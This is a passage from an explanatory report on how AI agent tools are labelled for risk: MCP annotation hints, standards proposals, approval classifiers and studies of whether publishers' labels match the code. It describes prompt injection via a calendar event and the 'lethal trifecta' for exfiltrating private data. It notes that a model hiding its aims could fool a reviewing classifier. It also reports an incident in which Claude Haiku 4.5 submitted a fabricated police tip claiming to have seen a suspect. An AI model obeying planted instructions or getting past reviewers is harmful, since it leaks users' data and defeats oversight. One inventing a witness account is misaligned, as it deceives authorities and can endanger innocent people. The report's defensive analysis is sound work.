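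Models do better on simpler questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares a model's labels for 538 MCP tools with those of three people. The model agreed with them on the main type of action for 95.8% of the tools, on the sensitivity of the data for 85.7%, and on whether the tool reaches outside parties for 86.6%. In *How are AI agents used?*, human experts agreed with a model on how directly each tool acts on the world for 81% of a sample of tools.

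All these ratings still depend on what the publisher wrote. A model can supply a hint that the publisher left out, but it lacks the publisher's knowledge of what the code does. The people who labelled the 538 tools also saw only the names, descriptions and argument lists, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that either was right about the code. If a tool called "archive" deletes orders, both would probably rate it as safe.

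Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, keep models out of the final rating. Their system scores a call by whether another call could reverse it, using relations between tools that a human curator writes by hand. A model can draft an entry, but the draft doesn't count until the curator accepts it. A call with an exact inverse scores close to 1. One that can be compensated at a cost scores

```
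score = confidence × (1 − loss)
```

so a flight change with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 for the fee would get 0.81. Anything that sends an effect outside the system scores 0. If reversal takes several steps, the lowest score counts, and the system blocks calls below 0.80.

The researchers tried it with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task performance improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Retail performance mostly got worse, probably because the system blocked returns and exchanges that customers had legitimately requested. The airline gains may not come from the ratings. With one model, a version that accepted only exact inverses did about as well as the full system, even though it refused nearly every change because the airline's tools have no exact inverses. The researchers measured completed tasks, not prevented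 harm, but the results suggest that reversibility alone is a poor test for a shop, where the agent's job includes issuing refunds that are hard to reverse.

### The state of the resource

The text of a call may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. Even a very good classifier can't distinguish these cases if it receives only the command.

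Their system, CAPER, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It lists the files that changed and the connections the command tried to make, and a model decides whether these effects fit the user's request. If they don't, CAPER restores the earlier state. In tests where the harmful behaviour was inside a program the command called, systems that judged only text, including auto mode, let most of the harm through. CAPER prevented nearly all of it and rarely blocked a harmless version of the same task. The researchers ran auto mode with models from other companies, so its exact scores don't apply to the product Anthropic's customers use.

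A model that predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned also prevented most of the harm. But it blocked more than half of the harmless tasks, because its predictions were uncertain. So facts about the project would help the classifier more than stricter instructions.

This works for files, which a program can copy and restore, but not for the refund, because the money would leave before the model had judged the result. The payment company can check whether someone has already refunded order 4417, but the classifier can't unless the agent looks it up and the host passes the answer on. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive such answers.

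### A maker that judges its own agent

Anthropic makes Claude Code and both the model that runs it and the model that approves its actions. It also reported most of the results above. Like a tool publisher, the company has a commercial reason to keep interruptions rare, and it advertises that auto mode users in business accounts produce about 25% more code changes.

Two models from the same company may also share blind spots. If Claude misreads "clean up the PR", a classifier built on another Claude model may misread it the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier, but doesn't help if both models make the same mistake independently. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

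Anthropic published an unflattering miss rate and explained its cause, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding the weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers inspect and change the rules. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default policy as open source, and Claude Code can print its full list of rules. Recent versions of Claude Code also let users choose a different model for the classifier, although the example in Anthropic's documentation is another Claude model.

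A shop that doesn't want to depend on the maker's judgement can write a fixed rule that requires an approval prompt for every refund. Claude Code applies that rule before the classifier checks the call. An employee then decides whether to approve the refund, and may have already answered 50 prompts that day.

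## What a fixed label cannot express, and the standards proposed to fix it

The developer of the refund tool labels it once, before any customer has asked for a refund. That label then has to fit every later call, whatever the amount and whatever the agent has read before it. If no label can do that, someone has to rate each call as it is made, and the case for having the publisher declare the risk level is much weaker.

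Developers who work on MCP have proposed ways to make the label more precise in Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). As of December 2026, none of the proposals for new risk labels has become part of the standard.

### Rating the call instead of the tool

A tool called manage_files might read or delete a file, depending on one argument. Because it can delete, its publisher has to label it destructive, and a host that respects the label asks for approval even when the agent is only reading a file. Some models also avoid the tool because it looks dangerous.

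SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposes that the host ask the server about the specific call before making it. The author is Sam Morrow of GitHub. Under his proposal, a publisher whose tool supports such questions sets a field called resolve to true. Before a refund of 40 euros, the host would send this:

```
{ "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": { "name": "refund",
              "arguments": { "order": "4417", "amount": 40 } } }
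```

The server replies with the tool's full definition, shortened here to the part that matters:

```
{ "tool": { "name": "refund",
            "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false,
                             "destructiveHint": false } } }
```

For the larger refund, the host sends the same question with a different amount, and the developer's code returns a different label:

```
{ "method": "tools/resolve",
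  "params": { "name": "refund",
              "arguments": { "order": "4417", "amount": 4000 } } }

{ "tool": { "name": "refund",
            "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false,
                             "destructiveHint": true } } }
```

No money has moved yet. The host can now forward the small refund and show the large one to the employee. If the server doesn't answer, the host falls back on the label from the tool list. That label describes the worst case, so a failure leads to an extra prompt rather than an unchecked refund.

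This works better for manage_files than for refunds. Reading and deleting differ in whether they destroy something, but a refund of 4,000 euros deletes no more than a refund of 40. The developer has to use "destructive" to mean "large" and then pick a limit, which only the shop can sensibly choose. Existing hosts also might not respond as the shop hopes. VS Code skips its prompt only for read-only tools, so it would prompt for both refunds. Codex would too, unless the developer labeled the payment system closed-world.

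Asking a server to rate an action can also do harm, because the question contains the action's arguments. That hardly matters for an order number and an amount. But if the host asks an unfamiliar mail server to rate an email, the server receives the text before anyone has approved sending it. A careful host would therefore ask only servers it already trusts with the data.

Reviewers mostly liked the proposal. Connor Peet of Microsoft asked what the host should do if the returned definition has a different argument schema from the one the model used, since the call might no longer be valid. Another reviewer, findleyr, wanted to avoid needing several separate queries before every call, so Morrow changed the reply from a set of annotations to the whole tool definition. Later versions could then add costs or required scopes. A reply that listed the scopes for a particular call would also solve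 Morrow's problem with public and private repositories.

Developers can get part of the benefit without a new standard. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy recommends splitting a tool that does several things into one tool per action, so that each fixed label is accurate. The shop's developer could offer a small_refund tool whose schema caps the amount at 100 euros and a separate tool for anything larger. The developer would still have to get the limit from the shop, and an agent could exceed it in total by sending forty small refunds.

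### The lethal trifecta

Even a perfect rating of one call can miss a danger that comes from earlier calls. In June 2025 Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the best-known case, in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions planted in an email or a web page, so whoever writes the untrusted content can try to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

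The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event. The agent read the event through an MCP calendar server and then used a local tool that runs code. The demonstration depended on the code tool, which would have been just as dangerous if the host's maker had built it in. But MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble, because users routinely connect tools from several publishers.

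The support agent meets all three conditions whenever it handles a complaint. For order 4417 it opens a Confidential file, reads text written by a stranger and sends an email. Banning the combination would stop the agent from handling complaints, so the host has to track what the agent has read and apply a stricter rule to whatever it sends afterwards.

MCP's current hints give the host little information about risk. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) points out that openWorldHint covers both reading from outside and sending to the outside, so a web search that may bring in hostile text gets the same label as an email that may send out a customer's file. No hint marks private data.

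### How SEP-1913 would mark results

SEP-1913, which Morrow wrote with Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let a server attach marks to the data it returns. The November 2025 version had five: sensitiveHint, privateHint, openWorldHint, maliciousActivityHint and attribution. According to gyorgy, sensitiveHint could be low, medium or high.

The list has since grown. In April 2026 Kapil Sharma of Microsoft submitted a reference implementation in Python, which kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, describes. Its fields cover:

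- the kind of sensitive data, such as health records, personal details, financial data or credentials
- the destinations of a tool's inputs and outputs
- the severity of the outcome
- attribution, which records where data came from
- signs of malicious activity

The severity field comes closest to a risk level for the action itself. Combined with SEP-1862, it would let the developer give the 4,000-euro refund a higher severity without calling it destructive.

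The host would combine the marks as the session goes on, much as a document takes the highest label among its sources. With the field names from the first version, the rules amount to this:

```
sensitive(session)   = max( sensitive(session), sensitive(result) )
private(session)     = private(session)   or  private(result)
openWorld(session)   = openWorld(session) or  openWorld(result)
attribution(session) = attribution(session) ∪ attribution(result)
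```

By the time the agent proposes the email about order 4417, the session is both open-world and private, so the host can hold the email.

The host has to store the marks. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that the July version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so a server no longer has to store anything between calls. SEP-1913 lets the host send the marks with each request, which would allow a mail server to refuse text marked private. A server can also mark items individually. If a search returns ten emails and one is confidential, the host could drop that email and keep confidential text out of the session.

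As in FIDES, the marks accumulate and are never removed. If a support agent works through a morning's complaints in one session, the host will soon hold all the agent's emails, though shorter sessions would help.

The host's assumption about a result with no marks matters a great deal. FIDES by default treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, while MCP's existing hints default to the worst case. *APPA* (2026), a research system, uses a separate value, "unknown", which ranks neither above nor below trusted or suspicious. This seems the best of the three for an organisation that has just begun to label its tools, because the administrator can tell unlabelled results from flagged ones.

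SEP-1913 also doesn't specify which servers may receive a file marked as sensitive. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that MCP has no field for the sensitivity level of data a server is cleared to handle, and proposes a check on top of the protocol instead. With this check, the shop could clear its own mail server for Confidential text but not a translation tool from an unknown publisher.

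None of these proposals stops a server from giving false labels. As gyorgy puts it, a server that does so in the tool list can do the same in a tools/resolve reply or on a result. A false warning still only gives the shop an extra prompt, but if the server leaves a mark off, the file can be sent out.

### Effects that a host can't confirm or undo

If an agent loses its connection while paying a supplier's invoice, it may have no way to find out whether the payment went through. It can pay again and risk paying twice, record the invoice as paid and risk leaving the supplier unpaid, or ask for the money back to be safe and risk being refunded money it never sent. Trofimov and Novikov treat all three as guesses about a fact that the tool should have supplied.

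MCP's idempotentHint helps only with the first bet, and only slightly, because it provides no key, an identifier that would let the server recognise two requests as the same payment. In November 2025, MCP added tasks, in which the server returns a reference number that the client can use to check on progress. If the connection drops before the number arrives, the agent still can't find out what happened to its request.

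In another of their examples, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total of 1,600 euros exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight ticket is non-refundable. Better labels on the two tools would have helped only if they had shown beforehand that this particular ticket was non-refundable. A price quote from the airline's tool, or a reservation that expires by itself, would have been more useful.

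Trofimov and Novikov describe eight failures of this sort and derive what a tool would have to offer for a host to rule each one out. They then check the list against MCP's annotations and find that none of the eight capabilities is fully expressible:

| What goes wrong | What the host would need | Can MCP's hints express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment goes out twice | A way to recognise the repeat | Partly |
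| The agent finishes a job although a required payment never happened | A reliable record of the outcome, and a way to complete several actions together | No |
| The agent reverses a payment that never happened | The outcome, before it reverses anything | No |
| A cancelled trip leaves a paid ticket behind | A declared way to undo the booking, or a provisional one | No |
| An offer letter goes out before the approval | A preview, or a hold that expires | No |
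| Invitations name a room whose booking has lapsed | A record of which action relied on which | No |
| Two agents publish conflicting updates to one file | An agreed order of access | No |
| A supplier acts on an offer that the company then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when | No |

Developers can build many of these capabilities into a single tool. For example, a payment tool can accept a key as an ordinary argument and explain it in the description. But then every host has to learn each tool's own convention, which is the problem a shared label was supposed to solve. Trofimov and Novikov derive the requirements from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. They don't measure how often the failures occur, so the table shows what MCP lacks but not how much each gap matters.

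The nearest proposal is reversibleHint, one of three hints raised in a public discussion in March 2026. According to Dumbris, it would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. The other two are sensitiveHint, which would mark tools that handle sensitive data, and egressHint, which would mark tools that can send data out.

Publishers now have to force such cases into destructiveHint. Arcade, which makes software for building agent tools, gives developers a rule in *Add metadata to your tools*. A deletion that goes to a trash folder still counts as destructive if the folder empties itself, while archiving that the user can fully reverse doesn't. The rule is reasonable, but the host can't learn from it how long the trash folder keeps the file. A yes-or-no reversibleHint would have the same weakness, since the agent would need to know the flight's cancellation fee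 and deadline.

### SEP-1984 and the smaller proposals

SEP-1984 proposes a comprehensive set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft because it was not clear to him "exactly how a client would behave differently".

Large companies are the main audience for such fields. Ania Musial, who leads AI platform products at Bloomberg, told a developers' conference that MCP provides interoperability without guardrails or governance, according to AAIF's *Building Trust Into the Protocol*. Developers of highly autonomous agents, however, often regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, the Model Context Protocol blog reports. This explains part of the slow progress, since people who don't want prompts have little reason to argue about the fields that trigger them.

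Three narrower proposals, SEP-1487, SEP-1560 and SEP-1561, would each add a single hint (trustedHint, secretHint and unsafeOutputHint respectively), but none had a sponsor among the maintainers in March 2026. SEP-711, an earlier proposal for trust annotations, became part of SEP-1913. A proposed taskHint ended up outside the annotations, in a separate field about how a tool runs, because the maintainers didn't consider it a description of behaviour.

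### Five questions for a new field

The maintainers want to keep the set of hints small. In March they published five questions to ask of any addition. Suppose the shop's developer proposes a hint called movesMoney:

1. **What would a client do differently?** A host could ask for approval before any call to a tool that moves money. If the developer couldn't name such a change, the field probably wouldn't belong in the protocol.
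2. **Does the hint need trust to be useful?** Only when its value is false, because a host can act on a warning from anyone.
3. **Would _meta be enough?** MCP lets publishers add private fields under _meta. A shop that runs both the host and the tool server could put movesMoney there today and try it out, but hosts made by other companies would ignore it.
4. **Does it help with combinations of tools?** Only a little. The host could ask for more scrutiny when a tool that moves money follows one that reads strangers' text.
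5. **Is it a hint or a contract?** The field is a hint as long as a wrong value costs only a missed or unnecessary prompt.

The last question is the most useful for sorting the proposals. Suppose the developer went further and proposed a field guaranteeing that a tool never refunds more than 100 euros. A shop that relied on it would lose money whenever the guarantee was false. The maintainers would call that a contract and tell the developer to enforce the limit in the authorization layer or the software that runs the tool, where the payment company can refuse the call.

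By this test, SEP-1862 remains a hint, since a host that gets no answer falls back on the cautious label. SEP-1913 is harder to classify. A mark that adds a prompt is a hint, but a company that uses the marks to keep customer data from leaving is treating them as a contract. It can rely on them for this only if it controls the servers or checks the data by other means. Dumbris suggests one such means, a proxy that derives labels from a tool's behaviour at runtime.

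### OpenAPI and WebMCP

OpenAPI, a related standard, defines no field for risk, but it lets anyone add a field whose name begins with "x-", as OpenAI did to mark consequential actions.

API Evangelist (2026) counted these private fields in 17,615 documents from 7,213 API providers and found 1,993 different ones. Only ten providers used any field for turning API operations into tools for agents, under thirteen different names between them. Some of these fields only group operations or supply a description for the model. An agent's host therefore can't expect a company's API description to include a risk level, beyond what the HTTP method suggests.

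The early 2026 draft of WebMCP, a proposed standard through which web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser, had a read-only hint much like MCP's. This hint distinguishes a shop's search box from its checkout, but not a small order from a large one.

### Where the proposals stand

The Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and Reichel, has brought the proposals together since April 2026. It also discusses whether labels should be able to change between calls and whether results should carry them. The group can only advise, because Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* excludes binding changes to the specification from the group's work. A working group must sponsor a proposal before formal review. The current Model Context Protocol roadmap assigns annotations to a Core Primitives working group, which the maintainers planned to form during the same period.

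| Proposal | What it would add | Status as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | A rating for one particular call | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Marks on results, carried through the session | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft |
| SEP-1487, SEP-1560, SEP-1561 | One hint each | No sponsor in March, absent from the group's agenda since |
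| SEP-711 | Trust annotations | Merged into SEP-1913 |
| sensitiveHint, egressHint, reversibleHint | Separate hints for sensitive data, sending and undoing | Under discussion, not adopted |

"Draft" means a proposal has a sponsor and is under informal review. According to Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a draft still has to pass a formal review by the core maintainers and then get a finished reference implementation. Proposals without a sponsor close after six months, so the three single-hint proposals have probably lapsed. None of the new labels appear in the July release or in Model Context Protocol's list of changes since then.

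The next release is due on 30 March 2027. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced in November that every proposal must be final two and a half months before its release, which means mid-January for this one. A proposal that misses the deadline waits for the following release. To make the March release, SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 would have to get from informal review to a finished implementation in about six weeks, over the holidays. September 2027 is a much more realistic target for either of them. Until then, a publisher who wants to distinguish a refund of 40 euros from one of 4,000 has to split the tool or use a private field.

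## How many actions are labelled, and whether the labels are true

None of the proposed labels can become part of MCP before 2027, so for now hosts have only the four existing hints. These help only if publishers fill them in correctly. MCP's official registry is a public list where anyone can publish a tool server. Excluding one very large publisher, about half of the tools in it have a hint. Nobody knows how many of those hints are true. No published study seems to have compared them with the tools' code on a large scale, though a few come close.

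### Two counts of one registry

Two studies from September 2026 counted the hints in the registry and reported seemingly opposite results. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 58.8% of tools had no hints, while Trofimov and Novikov found that 74.0% had at least one.

Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Of the 400, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none.

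Trofimov and Novikov studied hosted servers, which clients reach over the internet. In late July they asked all 9,234 in the registry for their lists of tools, and 4,838 sent one. The researchers recorded the hints on all 98,291 tools without calling any of them.

Most of the difference comes from one publisher, Pipeworx. It runs 1,274 of the hosted servers and supplies 45% of the tools, and it fills in all four hints for every tool.

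| | Afsar | Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of server | Local, from npm | Hosted | Hosted |
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 | 54,064 |
| At least one hint | 41.2% | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | Not reported | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Declared destructive | Not reported | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Without Pipeworx, the two studies still differ by 12 percentage points, but Afsar's sample is too small to conclude much from that. One of its servers offers 300 tools, and since servers label all their tools or none, whether that one server is labelled changes the result by 11 points. There may also be a real difference, because companies that host their own servers are more likely to want a place in an app directory that requires hints.

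Afsar made the same measurement on a hand-picked set of well-known servers, where only 41.5% of the tools lacked hints. Anyone who judges the registry by its popular servers will therefore overestimate how common labelling is. The shop would have a 63% chance of getting a server with no hints if it picked a working local one at random.

### Hints that nobody chose

A publisher can set a tool's hints without considering what the tool does. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, 39.9% of tools are marked read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world. The figure falls to 7.3% when tools from one publisher, Pipeworx, are excluded, so most of these values come from that publisher's template. The template may be right for every tool it covers, but a host can't determine whether anyone checked.

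Filling in hints from a template is a sensible way to label a large collection of tools. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* does this for ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. The code starts from general defaults, then applies overrides for the tool's type, its category, and finally the individual tool. Database queries count as read-only by default, so if a database tool also writes, somebody has to notice and override the default.

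Coding agents probably fill in many hints too. *How are AI agents used?* found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. An agent may label a tool well, but the case for relying on publishers' labels depends on the publisher knowing the code. A publisher who has read neither the code nor the hints knows no more about the tool than the host does.

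Many hints also add no information. More than half of the tools in the hosted census are marked read-only but also set destructiveHint, which has no meaning for a read-only tool. That hint is present on 65.8% of tools but applies to only 12.9%.

The variation in servers' hints is better evidence of care. Among hosted servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of values. This doesn't contradict Afsar's finding that local servers label everything or nothing, because Afsar recorded whether hints were present, not their values.

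The share of tools declared destructive, 3.1%, looks low. When Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they judged 319 of 1,519 (21%) to be destructive. The comparison is loose, since the samples differ and they also counted tools that send messages or move money. Still, they estimate that 70% of destructive tools (margin of error 43 to 88%) have neither a destructive hint nor their own confirmation step. Most publishers of destructive tools seem to rely on MCP's cautious defaults for the warning, but many hosts ignore those defaults.

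### Descriptions that don't match the code

Researchers have checked the descriptions that accompany the hints. In June 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code on 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program works in three steps:

1. It collects the tool's name, arguments and description, together with the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It follows that function's calls to other functions in the project, up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests.
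2. It asks a language model whether the description and the code agree, then separately asks whether they conflict. The first question makes the model too trusting, and the second makes it too suspicious.
3. If the two answers differ, the model reads both sets of reasons and decides.

The program flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Excluding the 2,170 tools with no description, the program flagged 11.2%.

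People then checked 200 flagged tools and 200 that had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the others had a mismatch the program had missed. Most tools passed, so even a low miss rate adds up:

```
flagged correctly:    1,907 × 0.96   ≈ 1,831
missed:              15,123 × 0.025  ≈   378
estimated mismatches: 2,209 / 17,030 ≈   13%
```

So about one in eight tool descriptions probably doesn't match the tool's code, though five misses are too few for a precise estimate.

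Most mismatches wouldn't endanger the shop. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the flagged cases, the description overstates what the tool can do. About a quarter of the cases involve an effect that the description leaves out, such as changing a file's permissions or sending data elsewhere. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. Another, which sends orders to a financial exchange, is described as requiring the user to approve each order first, but its code submits the order immediately. If the refund tool were also described as requiring approval, the shop might switch off its own prompt because it thought the tool already had one.

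Shi and colleagues' result shows how careful publishers are in general, but it is only indirect evidence of how far a host can trust readOnlyHint, because they didn't look at the hints. A publisher may describe a tool wrongly but still correctly mark it as destructive, or the reverse.

### The nearest thing to a test of the hints

Yao and colleagues come closest to testing whether the hints are true, as a by-product of another calculation. They considered what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive. Destructive tools could then run without approval only if their hints wrongly marked them as safe, and such tools account for 5.4% of host-tool combinations. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers added destructive tools that their search program had missed.

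At least one destructive tool in ten may therefore carry a hint to the host that it is low-risk. A program extracted these hints from the source code, so some may have been misread. The bigger problem is that definitions of "destructive" differ. A publisher who follows MCP's definition can accurately mark an email tool as non-destructive, while Yao and colleagues would count the same tool as destructive.

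Part of the 10.6% is thus a disagreement about a definition. But a refund of 4,000 euros costs the shop the same whether the hint was false or only used a narrow definition.

A proper test would take a random sample of labelled tools, have people check each hint against the code using MCP's definitions, and count how many hints overstate the risk and how many understate it. Shi and colleagues' program could probably do much of this if someone added the hints to its input. Until someone runs such a test, any claim that publishers' hints are mostly accurate or mostly worthless is a guess.

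### Servers that change after installation

A correct label can become wrong when the tool changes. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version in the registry. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet address, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

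Most silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and many of those were probably improvements. The typical server that changed first did so within a day, which suggests a publisher fixing a new release. Afsar cites an earlier study by Bharti in which only 8.6% of servers had their descriptions rewritten over 89 days. Kraishan's figure is 36.4%, but it covers up to eleven months and excludes servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, it is about 15%, so the two studies are compatible.

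The more worrying cases are 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, that moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most were ordinary migrations. But the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients that already use the server. The shop's agent could therefore start sending refunds to a stranger instead of the developer it chose.

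The registry doesn't show how often publishers change their hints, because none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. If a developer changed the refund tool's hint from destructive to read-only, the registry would not record the change.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. However, only 56% of the findings from Kraishan's scanner were correct in a hand-checked sample, and careless publishers may be more likely both to make silent changes and to have security problems. Silent changes could still be a quick way to choose which servers to inspect first.

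### What publishers gain from a wrong label

MCP's cautious defaults can lead developers to label their tools accurately. A developer explained on DEV Community, a site for programmers, why they had added read-only hints to the site's own MCP server. ChatGPT had presented all of the server's tools as able to write, although they only read. With the hints, ChatGPT displayed the tools correctly.

A vendor can get the same reward for a false label. StackOne (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, tells customers that agents can use its hints to decide what "runs unattended". The company derives these hints from a field on each action that records whether it reads or writes. That method is reasonable, and nothing suggests that StackOne mislabels its tools. But a competitor with less accurate labels and fewer prompts would seem more convenient until something went wrong.

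A publisher might also exaggerate the danger. If the refund tool's developer marks every tool as destructive and an agent later pays out 4,000 euros by mistake, the developer can say that the host received a warning and an employee clicked "approve". The employee probably approved the payment without reading the prompt, after seeing dozens of others about harmless lookups.

There is little sign so far that publishers exaggerate risk, since they label so few tools as destructive. They don't need to exaggerate, because leaving the hints blank protects them almost as well. Under MCP, hosts are supposed to assume the worst about a tool with blank hints, so the publisher can blame a host that didn't. Leaving hints blank also takes no work and can't be false labelling. This may be the main reason why so many tools have no hints.

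Deliberate attacks seem rarer than carelessness. Kraishan's scanner checked the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions to the model and found none, though it would have missed well-disguised ones.

### The experience with app privacy labels

Phone app stores have a similar system, in which developers themselves fill in labels listing the data their apps collect. Apple has required these labels since December 2020, and Google since 2022.

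In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the privacy labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers all of a company's products, while a label covers one app. The Lalaine study avoided that problem by comparing the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' code, and it also found that wrong labels were widespread. Nobody has published an equivalent study of MCP's hints.

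The app stores' rule got developers to fill in the labels. OpenAI's requirement that ChatGPT apps include hints will probably get developers to label their tools too, but there is no obvious reason to expect those hints to be more accurate than the app stores' labels.

A wrong label is also more dangerous on a tool than on an app. A phone's operating system asks the user before an app can read their location, whatever the app's label says, but a local tool server can usually read and delete whatever the user can. Shi and colleagues add that people can use experience and judgement to partly make up for a poor app description, whereas an agent uses a tool's description directly to decide what to call.

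### What a registry could check

The official registry currently verifies very little. More than a third of the servers in Afsar's sample didn't start, which a registry could detect automatically.

Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes something much stricter for the company's own registry of vetted servers. Reviewers would compare the hints with the source code, and a tool marked read-only "should be proven to not write to any external state". Proof is a lot to ask of ordinary software. But a registry could refute many false hints by running the tool:

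| Hint | A test that could refute it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Call the tool on a test account and compare the data before and after | A write that only unusual arguments trigger |
| Not destructive | The same, looking for deleted or overwritten data | Harm that deletes nothing, such as a refund |
| Safe to repeat | Make the same call twice | A server that recognises a repeat only for a few minutes |
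| Closed-world | Run the server in a sandbox and record its connections | What a hosted server does on its publisher's machines |

Simple code scanners would help less. Kraishan checked the scanner's findings by hand and found that 93% of those about software dependencies without a fixed version were correct, but only 17% of those about command injection were. The scanner can recognise a missing version from a line of text, whereas the danger of command injection depends on how the code uses a value. A line of text also doesn't show whether a write destroys something valuable. Judging by Shi and colleagues' results, a language model would probably do better, and a person could review the tools it flags.

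The reviewers could start with only some of the servers. In Shi and colleagues' data, 183 servers with three or more mismatches accounted for 60% of all mismatches.

Hosted servers are harder to check because, even if the publisher releases the source code, a registry can't easily confirm that the same code runs on the publisher's machines. According to Afsar, servers available only in hosted form rose from 42.6% of the registry in mid-July to 49.7% in late August.

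Kraishan recommends that the registry store every version of a server's tool definitions, and that users be asked to consent again when a server moves to a new host. Hosts could act sooner by storing the address and exact package that the user approved and warning about any difference. A host that also kept a copy of the tool list would detect when the refund tool's hint changed from destructive to read-only, but it wouldn't detect a change to the tool's code that left the hint the same.

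### Shell commands and clicks

Agents increasingly act through tools whose individual actions have no publisher to label them. According to *How are AI agents used?*, tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The study estimated use from downloads, so it doesn't show how often agents called the tools.

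The publisher of a shell tool can label the tool but not the commands that an agent will write. The people who wrote the commands, often decades ago, left no hints for agents. A host's maker can list commands that only read, but the name of a command isn't enough. The first of these lines lists old log files, and the second deletes them:

```
find . -name "*.log"
find . -name "*.log" -delete
```

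A host that reads the arguments can handle this case, but to handle a script that the agent has just written, it has to assess the script itself.

Clicks are harder to classify because the call contains even less information. The same instruction to a browser tool, to click a certain button, can open a menu or place an order. The website's owner knows what the button does but has usually labelled it only for people, with a word such as "Submit". The host could watch the request that the click produces and hold anything other than a GET. That would catch most forms, but it would also stop many searches and much of the background traffic from modern pages.

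### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an agent did limited but real harm with an unlabelled action. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, filled in the police tip form on the page and submitted it.

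The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The page contained no description, and the model had seen nobody. Its instructions barred it from buying things, opening or using accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic's report of 9 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

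The word "destructive" failed here much as it does in MCP's hint. A tip deletes nothing, so a literal reader would call it non-destructive, but it could have sent detectives after an innocent person. MCP's openWorldHint wouldn't have helped much, since it applies to everything a browser does on the public web, and a host that used it to decide when to ask for approval would ask at every page.

Anthropic, the deployer, had written rules in advance but hadn't thought of this form. The police department knew what the form was for but had no standard way to tell an agent. A classifier on the agent's side might have stopped the tip if it had received the page and the text of the form, because nothing in the task supported a claim to have witnessed anything. But the run was automated, with no employee to ask, so the classifier would have needed to refuse if its result was uncertain.

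The police department flagged the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. It called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

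## What happens when the layers disagree or rely on each other

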